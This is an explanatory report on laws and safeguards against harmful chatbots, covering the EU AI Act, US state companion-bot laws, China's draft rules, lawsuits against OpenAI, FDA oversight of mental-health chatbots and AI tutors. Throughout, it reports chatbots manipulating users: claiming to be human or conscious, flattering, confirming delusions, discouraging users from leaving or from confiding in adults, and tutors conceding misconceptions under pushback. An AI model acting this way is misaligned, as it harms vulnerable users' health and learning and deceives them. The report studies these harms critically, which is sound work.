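The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on manipulative AI, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a manipulative system only if several conditions all hold.

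| Condition | What it means for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Open argument from true facts doesn't count |
| The aim or the effect is to materially distort behaviour | The company need not have aimed at this if it happens |
| The technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision | Mere influence isn't enough |
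| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | A changed belief isn't enough by itself |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others | Minor losses and wasted time fall outside |

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It omits the conditions about technique and informed decisions, but the system must still materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Loneliness and grief aren't on the list, although companion chatbots appeal to people experiencing either.

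Wongbandue's case, which happened in the United States, shows how these clauses might work. He was 76 and cognitively impaired. The chatbot told him it was real, and he set out on a journey he would not otherwise have made and died after a fall on the way to a train. A company could still argue that a persona which flirts with everyone doesn't exploit anybody's age or disability, and that the fall wasn't a likely result. A claim under the deception clause looks stronger.

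The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give its interpretation of the bans, though only courts can interpret the Act with binding force. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the person is. Small harms can add up over time, which matters for a chatbot that someone uses every day. The Commission also interprets "purposefully" broadly, to include systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. On that reading, the ban could cover a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings. The guidelines give the example of a mental health chatbot that exploits disabled users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products.

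The Act's harm threshold leaves out many harms. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured smaller harms in their Google DeepMind experiments, partly because inflicting significant ones on participants would have been unethical. They also point out that a low-level harm to each person may be a large one for society. The damage manipulation does to someone's reasoning, which they call process harm, isn't enough by itself to meet the threshold.

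*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that European data protection authorities and the AI Act focus on whether a system's statements are correct, and so struggle to address sycophancy, reinforced bias and false impressions of consensus. Greater accuracy could make some of these problems worse, because people may stop checking a system that is usually right. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues support the narrower point that a chatbot can mislead people with true statements alone.

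### Emotion recognition, disclosure and high-risk systems

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat, at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It would generally prevent a school from using a tutor that adapts to pupils' heart rate and pupil size, as the chatbot in the virtual-reality experiment did, but it doesn't prevent someone from using the same system at home. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban also doesn't cover inferring emotions from the content of typed text, which is how an ordinary chatbot would detect sadness.

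The Act also requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Its heaviest duties, including risk management and human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that decides school admissions or grades students, but usually not general-purpose chatbots. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for some systems. The bans on manipulation and exploitation still apply.

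### American laws on companion chatbots

In the United States, states have acted first. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states that had such laws by September. Three of the laws were in force and nine were due to take effect in 2027. The table combines this list with dates from WashU Law and details of a newer Californian law.

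| State | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York, Hawaii | In force |
| California (SB 243) | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Oregon, Washington | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| California (Adam's Law) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Idaho, Nebraska | Start on 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | Start during 2027 |

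All twelve states require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and all require companies to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. New York and Washington also require reminders every three hours in long conversations, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Washington goes furthest on deception by requiring companies to stop chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human, while several other states forbid this only with minors. Some of the laws also restrict chatbots that present themselves as therapists.

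Ten of the twelve states give minors extra protection, generally against sexual content, emotional manipulation and designs that maximise engagement. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Washington's list of manipulative techniques includes imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. Connecticut is stricter and forbids companies from offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. Oregon requires clinical expertise in deciding how a chatbot should respond to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information.

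It is less clear which products these laws cover. Most apply to chatbots with human-like features that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that California's definition leaves companies unsure whether general-purpose chatbots count. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology firms have tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products.

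### Adam's Law and children's memory settings

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, sets few rules for product design. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and must publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm. They must also give users they know to be minors a break reminder at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

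Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more detailed law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

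The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), regulates personalisation directly. For users under 18, companies must by default switch off "persistent conversational memory", the use of earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change this. Companies may still keep information needed for safety or for the child's preferences. For users aged 16 and over, they may also store old chats so that users can continue them, provided they don't build lasting profiles from them. Other defaults turn off push notifications and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day.

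Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- discouraging the child from telling an appropriate adult about a health or safety concern
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child
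- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context"

Some of these rules fit the evidence well. The first would cover several of the replies that kept people from leaving companion apps, and the third covers the claims of sentience that appeared in nearly all of the harmed users' logs. The rule on flattery covers only excessive praise, so it would miss a chatbot that confirms a false belief in a neutral tone. For example, a chatbot could agree calmly and in detail with a teenager who wrongly thinks that classmates are plotting against them.

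Advertising rules also prohibit companies from targeting ads using what a child reveals about themselves in conversation, but allow age-appropriate ads based on interests the child expresses during the session.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but the new design rules do not start until 1 July. Unless another provision covers those six months, California will require less for children during that time than it does now. SB 243's general rules on disclosure and suicide will still apply.

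Adults keep their memory features and face none of the new limits, unless a company chooses to apply the children's protections to everyone. This avoids treating adults like children, but the law would not have protected Eugene Torres or Allan Brooks, the two men in the best-known accounts of delusional spirals.

### China's rules on human-like services

China has taken a broader approach. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, providers could not design services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or create addiction. They also could not manipulate users into unreasonable decisions or damage users' relationships with other people.

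The draft required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and watch for extreme emotions or dependence. If a user clearly threatened suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Minors needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and services could not imitate an elderly user's relatives.

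These provisions come closer to addressing epistemic isolation than anything in the American laws, and they protect adults as well as children. They also require much more surveillance, since a provider can't assess every user's emotions and dependence without analysing private conversations. Where the state already censors online speech, people may have good reason to fear what else a company would do with that analysis.

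### What attorneys general have done

US state attorneys general can use general consumer protection laws without waiting for a chatbot law. According to Moore and colleagues, 42 of them wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits and for companies to notify users who had received harmful outputs, though the letter itself couldn't compel companies to comply.

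According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot when it sued the maker of Character.AI in early 2026. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 12 June on behalf of 42 states.

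On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively promised safety, especially to parents, when its product was harmful. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They cite its sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and dependency. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

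Arizona's complaint also alleges a form of isolation. It accuses ChatGPT of encouraging teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discouraging them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, break reminders and a version of the model for teenagers, though "no system can be perfect". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards, in August. The company said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and asked for industry-wide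 rules.

The complaints allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create dependency, but its business incentives alone can't prove this. OpenAI's averages show that typical teenage use is brief, but the alleged harms concern unusual users, whose use an average doesn't reveal. The courts may get better evidence than researchers have had, because the states can demand internal documents and test results. A separate Californian suit against OpenAI in November concerns cybersecurity incidents, not harm to people talking to ChatGPT.

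Consumer protection law has an advantage over the chatbot laws because it also protects adults and already applies. But a charge of deception depends partly on what a company promised, so OpenAI's many public statements about safety make it an easier target than a small companion app that promised very little.

### Harms that fall between design and law

Putting product measures beside the European and American laws shows where each has the most effect.

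| Harm | What product design can do | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | Detect warning signs and offer help, less reliably in long chats | Crisis protocols in all twelve states |
| Posing as a human | Forbid it for every persona | Disclosure in the EU and all twelve states, and a ban in Washington from January 2027 |
| Pressuring a user not to leave | Train the model to say a plain goodbye | Limits for minors in several states; for adults in the EU, a ban only where significant harm is likely |
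| Agreeing with an adult's false belief | Train for correction and store memories more carefully | Usually nothing specific before serious harm is likely |
| Giving one-sided answers | Include the best opposing view | Almost nothing |
| Replacing friends and advisers | Suggest asking someone else | For some minors, a ban on discouraging them from seeking help |

Law works best where a regulator can point to a particular sentence, such as a chatbot's claim to be human. It has much more trouble with harm that builds up over many acceptable replies. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may receive fifty accurate reassurances in an evening without any of them breaking these rules. Someone else may stop consulting friends because the chatbot is quicker and kinder, even though it never criticised those friends.

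One-sided answers are hard to regulate because a law requiring balance would have to define it, and few people would want a government deciding which opposing views a chatbot must present. Companies have more freedom to make their chatbots balanced, but less reason to, because people tend to trust a model more when it shares their opinion.

Publishing results would help with several of these harms without dictating what a chatbot may say. A company could report how often its model corrects a false belief with memory on and off, or after 10 messages and after 1,000. Adam's Law goes partway by requiring risk assessments before release and independent audits. Companies' audit reports to California's attorney general will stay confidential, but from 2028 the attorney general must publish an annual report on the audits. These annual reports will cover only children's safety, and they may show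 whether companies followed the rules without showing whether the rules changed what happened to users.

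## Safeguards in health care

In the United States, a company that sells software as a treatment for depression normally has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the software is safe and effective, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't, even if depressed people use the chatbot as a therapist. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (Refoua, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) cites a charity's poll in which about 37% of British adults had used AI chatbots for mental health support, often because of long waits for care. Medical regulators therefore demand the most evidence for products that few patients have, and clinicians have to deal with the effects of the others.

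### What makes software a medical device

US law determines whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended purpose. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), its guidance on low-risk products, gives examples of both. Slides that the FDA (2025) showed to an advisory committee add a middle group of software, which the agency could regulate but chooses not to.

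| What the maker offers | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Help with relaxation or stress | Wellness product, with no review if the risk is low |
| Tracking of sleep, work and exercise that "may help living well with anxiety" | The same |
| A "Skill of the Day" for patients with diagnosed anxiety | A device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules |
| Help in treating an anxiety disorder | Not a wellness product, so device rules can apply |

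Two apps could therefore run the same model and give the same answers, yet only the one marketed as a treatment for anxiety might need the FDA's permission. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research organisation, told the committee that this distinction is flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

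The wellness exemption covers only low-risk products, and a chatbot that can reinforce a delusion arguably isn't low-risk. But the guidance's examples of risk are products such as lasers, sunlamps and implants, and it never mentions AI, as *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) points out. Moen's tracker, which an app maker publishes, counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, none of which used generative AI to treat or diagnose a mental health condition. The digital therapies the agency has let onto the market, such as Rejoyn for depression and Daylight for generalised anxiety, require a prescription and don't use generative AI.

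The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also considers a product's intended purpose, along with how much its software does. The World Health Organization, which cannot approve or ban products, warned in March 2026 that people, especially the young, were turning to generative AI for emotional support, which it saw as a problem for public mental health. According to Hopkins and colleagues, the WHO noted that these tools had not been designed or tested for mental health, and it wants clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness to help design any that people use for support.

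### Testing a chatbot like a doctor

In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression at home. The patient in the example had refused therapy but was willing to try software. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers thought such a product could reach people earlier, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to assess the patient first, partly to rule out physical causes and drug use, and to agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also suggested a one-tap route to human help and warnings about overuse. They were much less comfortable with selling the chatbot without a prescription, and least comfortable with one that diagnosed several conditions by itself.

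In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general. It proposes rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The paper states that it isn't guidance and changes no policy.

Under the proposal, developers would have to show competence somewhat as doctors do, first in standardised tests and then, where the risk justifies it, with real patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the details. Several of them fit the problems of personalised chatbots closely:

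- Testers would check whether the device resists giving too much reassurance, and whether it drifts out of its role over a long conversation.
- Sending everybody to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would missing a real emergency.
- Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make an instruction count as mere information.
- Testers would examine the finished product, not the underlying model alone.

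The last point matters because adding a memory system can make the same model much more sycophantic.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly favours this. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had warned the committee that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Monitoring can find rare harms that no affordable trial would detect, but only if someone records them, and the hospitals in the Vanderbilt and Danish studies didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots.

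A pilot programme called TEMPO already makes a version of this trade. Manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce its authorisation requirement while they collect data from real use. One participant, the London company Limbic, offers 20-minute phone therapy sessions with an AI voice, overseen by a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that the patients have depression or anxiety and are covered by Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people. Limbic has at least published a randomised, double-blind evaluation of its therapy software, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*.

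### Therapy chatbots and their trials

Purpose-built therapy chatbots differ from general ones in their training, their limits and often in who supervises them. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, is the best-known generative example. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the FDA committee that its developers first trained models on online support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but the replies were unsafe or ineffective. Experts then wrote training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A separate program looks for signs of a crisis and offers ways to get help.

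Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. They measured symptoms after four and eight weeks. The standard way to express the result is

$$d = \frac{\text{average improvement with Therabot} - \text{average improvement on the waiting list}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

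The effect sizes ($d$) were about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms. If improvements follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.85, which is a large effect, means that the average Therabot user improved more than about 80% of the people on the waiting list.

A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, though, because people on it get no attention and know they are still waiting. The FDA's advisers considered it a poor choice for such trials. The result is of little help to someone deciding whether to use Therabot instead of a human therapist or ChatGPT.

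The trial tested the software together with human supervision. Jacobson told the committee that staff monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary. This would be very hard to do for a general chatbot. OpenAI's 2025 estimates implied that about 1.2 million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Ten minutes of human review for each of them would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time staff, and would cover only the users whom the software flagged.

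A trial of this size also provides little evidence about rare harms. If none of $n$ users suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. With roughly 105 people using Therabot, the risk could be almost 3% even if none of them were harmed. Ruling out a risk above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users, and the result would apply to people prone to psychosis or mania only if the trial included them.

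Other trials of generative chatbots are smaller or less clinical. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* (Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser, 2026) searched for studies of young people up to November 2025 and found five, two of them randomised. The table compares those two with Therabot.

| Chatbot | People in the trial | Purpose | Compared with | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 US adults | Treating depression, anxiety and eating problems | Waiting list | 8 weeks |
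| Douyin companion | 657 young people in China | Emotional companionship | Waiting list | 4 weeks |
| Moa | 75 young people in South Korea | Reducing procrastination | The same app without the chatbot | 2 months |

Some of the five studies had promising results for depression, anxiety or distress, but none of them assessed harm systematically. Høgsdal and colleagues note that the absence of reported harm may only mean that nobody looked for it. The meta-analyses that favour therapy chatbots concern products built for that purpose, so they don't show that ChatGPT works equally well as a therapist.

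### What clinicians can do

In the simplest proposal, Refoua and colleagues want clinicians to ask every patient about AI use, without judgement, as they would ask about friends or sleep. What someone tells a chatbot, and why they prefer it to a person, can be useful clinical information even when the chatbot has done no harm.

If the answer suggests a problem, the clinician and patient can read some of the conversations together. This can show whether an odd belief appeared first in the patient's messages or the chatbot's, and let the patient see how easily the chatbot agreed. But someone who is acutely psychotic may read the conversations as further proof of the belief, so it is probably better to wait until they can consider other explanations. The chats are private, and a patient who feels forced to hand them over may stop talking to the clinician.

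Relatives may notice a change before any doctor does. Warning signs from the published cases include all-night sessions, secrecy about the chats, a belief that the chatbot is conscious or has a special mission for the user, and stopping medication on the chatbot's advice. Refoua and colleagues add anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable, and chats that replace conversations with friends or a therapist. None of these signs proves that the chatbot is to blame; all-night use, for example, can be a symptom of mania.

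A patient who has recovered can also agree on a plan in case the illness returns. Psychiatric services already use such plans, for example to record which treatments a patient prefers. Trials suggest that these plans can reduce compulsory admissions, though results vary. Morrin and colleagues have proposed a digital version, in which the patient decides while well how an AI system should respond to early signs of relapse.

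For clinicians who want to use a chatbot within therapy, Refoua and colleagues recommend a four-step protocol called SAFE AI:

1. Screen the patient beforehand and rule out active psychosis or severe dissociation (a feeling of detachment from oneself or reality).
2. Explain that the AI is a tool, and get informed consent about privacy.
3. Stay involved during the session and correct the AI's mistakes.
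4. Discuss the experience afterwards, and check that the patient hasn't become dependent on the AI or come to think it is conscious.

The order is sensible, but Refoua and colleagues call for studies to validate the protocol. The other proposals are based on experience with ordinary psychiatric care and haven't yet been shown to reduce harm from chatbots. The main reason to ask about AI use is that it takes only a minute.

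### State laws on AI therapy

In 2025 three US states passed laws aimed specifically at AI in mental health care, with quite different approaches.

| State | Main restriction | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients | Administrative uses, and chatbots that nobody offers as therapy |
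| Nevada | Companies may not present AI as able to provide professional mental health care | Administrative uses by professionals, and chatbots without such claims |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell users' identifiable data | Therapy-like chatbots that follow the rules |

Illinois's law seems to have a perverse effect. On its face, it would stop a therapist from offering patients a supervised product like Limbic's phone sessions, while those patients could still discuss their depression with ChatGPT every night. Utah allows purpose-built chatbots and regulates how they treat users. Refoua and colleagues recommend its disclosure rule as a model.

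The American Psychological Association takes a position between these. In its November 2025 health advisory, it tells people not to use chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. Vaile Wright, who spoke for the association at the FDA meeting, asked for stronger evidence before and after release and a public list of the digital mental health tools that the agency has cleared. Such a list would help patients tell tested products from ones that only look medical.

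### One patient and seven safeguards

In a hypothetical case, a 21-year-old student has slept about four hours a night for two weeks and has begun to think that car number plates carry messages for her. She asks a general-purpose chatbot what they mean. Its memory stores "is decoding messages in number plates", and later chats start from that note.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it would miss |
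|---|---|---|
| Medical device rules | Nothing, because nobody sells this chatbot as a treatment | The whole episode |
| State therapy laws | A chatbot marketed as a therapist | Friendly help with number plates |
| Crisis detection and staff review in a therapy chatbot | Suicidal messages, and probably the delusion if a person reads the chats | Anything she types into a different chatbot |
| A clinician's question about AI use | The chatbot's involvement | Everything before her first appointment |
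| Reading the chats together | When the idea first appeared, and what the chatbot added | Deleted chats, or all of them if she refuses |
| Her family | Lost sleep and withdrawal, perhaps weeks earlier | What she types in private |
| An advance plan | Early signs of a second episode | The first episode |

The last row describes a serious limitation. Most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode, so they would have had no reason to make a plan beforehand. In a first episode, the safeguards most likely to work early are the patient's family and the chatbot.

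Memory is also a problem after she recovers, because an innocent question about a parking fine could bring the subject back if the number-plate entry is still there. Before she goes home, she and her clinician could copy the relevant entries into her medical record and then delete them from the chatbot. Switching memory off would be safer, since ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't show everything, but she would lose some benefits, such as answers that take her medication into account.

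Her plan could include keeping the chatbot's memory off, letting her sister ask about the chats, and calling the clinic after two nights of very little sleep. She could also use personalisation to protect herself, with custom instructions that tell the chatbot not to interpret hidden messages and to suggest calling her sister instead. But she could delete these instructions once she became ill, and the chatbot might stop following them in a long conversation.

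### Who loses help when the rules get stricter

The main objection to restricting AI therapy is that many users have nobody else to turn to. Refoua and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 100 psychiatrists for Kenya's 50 million people. In an American survey they describe, 90% of people who used chatbots for mental health gave accessibility as a reason and 70% gave low or no cost. Evidence on digital tools in general gives the objection some support. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates such tools, told the FDA committee that they help most when people aren't receiving other care.

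Companies make a similar argument. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, told the committee that well-designed products carry low risk and that existing rules are enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Both organisations have an obvious commercial interest, but the shortage of therapists is real.

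One reply is that poor access is a reason to demand better tools, because people without a therapist also have nobody to notice when a chatbot goes wrong. Zuckerman doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings to seek it. Refoua and colleagues fear a two-tier system in which wealthier people see human therapists and everyone else gets software, as did the FDA's advisers. This reply is strongest where a cheap chatbot would replace existing care, and much weaker where people would otherwise have no care.

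The objection is also stronger against some rules than others. Requiring a chatbot to respond safely to suicidal users takes no help away from anyone. If companies are banned from calling a chatbot a therapist, people can still talk to it. A ban on supervised AI therapy does take help away, and it may push patients towards general chatbots that nobody has tested as treatment. Jacobson argued against prescription-only rules for much the same reason.

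The case for restriction is stronger for severe illness. Therabot's results concern depression, anxiety and eating problems, and they don't show that a chatbot can safely treat psychosis or mania. It seems reasonable to require a clinician's involvement for people with those conditions until trials include them. For an adult with mild depression who faces a six-month wait, a tested therapy chatbot with a route to human help is probably better than a general chatbot or no help.

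## Safeguards in education

A school can choose the AI tutor its pupils use in lessons and see how they use it, so it has more control than a clinic has over its patients' chatbots. The school loses that control when a pupil goes home and opens a general chatbot. Education also has randomised trials that separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of having a chatbot at all, while health care has few such trials.

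### What a tutor adapts

| What the tutor adapts | How this can help | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Questions are neither too easy nor too hard | A few mistakes mark the pupil as weak, and only easy work follows |
| Pace | Pupils practise where they need to and move on where they don't | The tutor moves on because a pupil claims to understand, or keeps questioning one who does |
| Examples | A familiar setting makes a new idea easier | In history or politics, examples that suit the pupil's opinions hide other viewpoints |
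| Tone | Encouragement keeps an anxious pupil working | The tutor confirms a misconception to be kind, or becomes a confidant |

A pupil can get a "weak" profile through ordinary arithmetic. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a common method in tutoring software, estimates the odds that a pupil has mastered a skill and updates them after every answer. Suppose that pupils who have mastered a skill slip up 10% of the time, and that those who haven't guess correctly 20% of the time. Then

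$$\text{odds after a wrong answer} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.1}{0.8}, \qquad \text{odds after a right answer} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.9}{0.2}$$

If a student's estimated chance of mastery starts at 50%, two careless mistakes reduce it to 1.5%, and the student then needs three right answers in a row to bring it back above 50%. This calculation leaves out learning between questions, which the full method includes and which speeds up recovery. A tutor that switches to easier material after the mistakes may never ask those three questions.

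*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that judging mastery by first attempts was unusable for a programming course in Taipei. Pupils rarely solved a problem at the first attempt, often because of typing slips, so the software would never have recorded any pupil as having mastered anything. The paper's own system also uses the number of serious attempts a pupil makes and what the pupil asks the chatbot.

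The risks of children confiding in AI begin before they start school. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* warns that an AI toy sold as a friend can misread a child's feelings, leaving the child without comfort from the toy or an adult.

### One wrong idea, two tutors

A hypothetical 13-year-old thinks that a rolling football stops because the force of the kick gets used up. In fact, friction slows the ball, and without friction or air resistance it would keep rolling. Her AI tutor's stored profile records that she plays football, gets discouraged easily and likes short answers.

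A student might tell an AI tutor that a rolling ball slows down because the force that set it moving fades. An agreeable tutor praises the example, confirms the mistaken explanation, and records the topic as understood, so the teacher's dashboard shows progress. When the class later discusses space probes that coast for years with their engines off, the student cannot explain why they keep moving.

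A tutor built to probe her reasoning can use the same profile. It asks how far the same kick would send the ball on grass, on a gym floor and on ice. She says it would go furthest on ice, and the tutor asks why the force would last longer there. Once she suggests that the grass is slowing the ball down, the tutor names friction and sets a new problem without hints to check that she can use the idea. If she objects that her notes say otherwise and asks not to be told she is wrong, the tutor can be gentle about the mistake without withdrawing the correction.

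AI tutors can also keep probing for too long. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the British company Eedi, human tutors checked every message that an AI maths tutor drafted. Of the messages they changed, 44.3% needed a different pace, usually because the AI kept asking questions as the pupil lost patience.

### How often tutors give in

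In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested whether models keep to a correction when a student pushes back. They collected 360 misconceptions in six subjects. In each test conversation, a scripted student states a misconception, the model replies, the student applies one of three kinds of pressure, and the model replies again. The table shows how often the model's second reply accepted or blurred the misconception.

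| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced jargon that doesn't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| "My notes say I'm right" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| "Please don't tell me I'm wrong" | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The true rates may be higher. Two models judged the replies, and the researchers settled their disagreements. When the researchers checked 98 replies that both models had passed, they found that 10 were sycophantic. When GPT-5.2 judged its own replies, it flagged none of them, although the final labels counted 322 as failures. A company that uses its own model to test its tutor could therefore miss the problem completely.

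Some educators would defend part of this behaviour, because blunt correction can make learners give up and a tutor sometimes should defer to a teacher's notation. Kasneci and Kasneci accept both points and count a reply as a failure only if it makes a concession on the misconception itself. Their test doesn't show how often real pupils apply such pressure or whether they learn less as a result.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured how sycophantic chatbots affect people. In the study, 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, with a different chatbot and a limit of 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both chatbots received the same analysis of the student's misconceptions, but one was also instructed to be sycophantic. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the less sycophantic chatbot, but only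 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

Students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. Students' well-placed confidence grew less with the sycophantic chatbot, but the number of correct beliefs they held didn't differ significantly. The researchers had asked students to write down their suspicions first, which gave the chatbot more to agree with, so the gap is probably larger than in ordinary use. Most students' failure to notice the difference is still a reason not to rely on pupils' ratings when choosing a tutor.

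### Learning gains and losses

A chatbot can also harm learning by doing students' work for them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students practised maths with one of two GPT-4 tutors or without AI. An ordinary chat interface raised practice grades by 48%, and a version with safeguards for learning raised them by 127%. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The safeguards largely prevented this loss.

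*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot helped students learn. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. On tests taken without help, those who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most AI users worked with the chatbot, mainly asking it to explain things, and only 9% had it do the work for them. That group's advantage in essay quality had disappeared a week later. Students chose how to use the tool, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits the losses that Bastani and colleagues found among students who used GPT-4 as a crutch.

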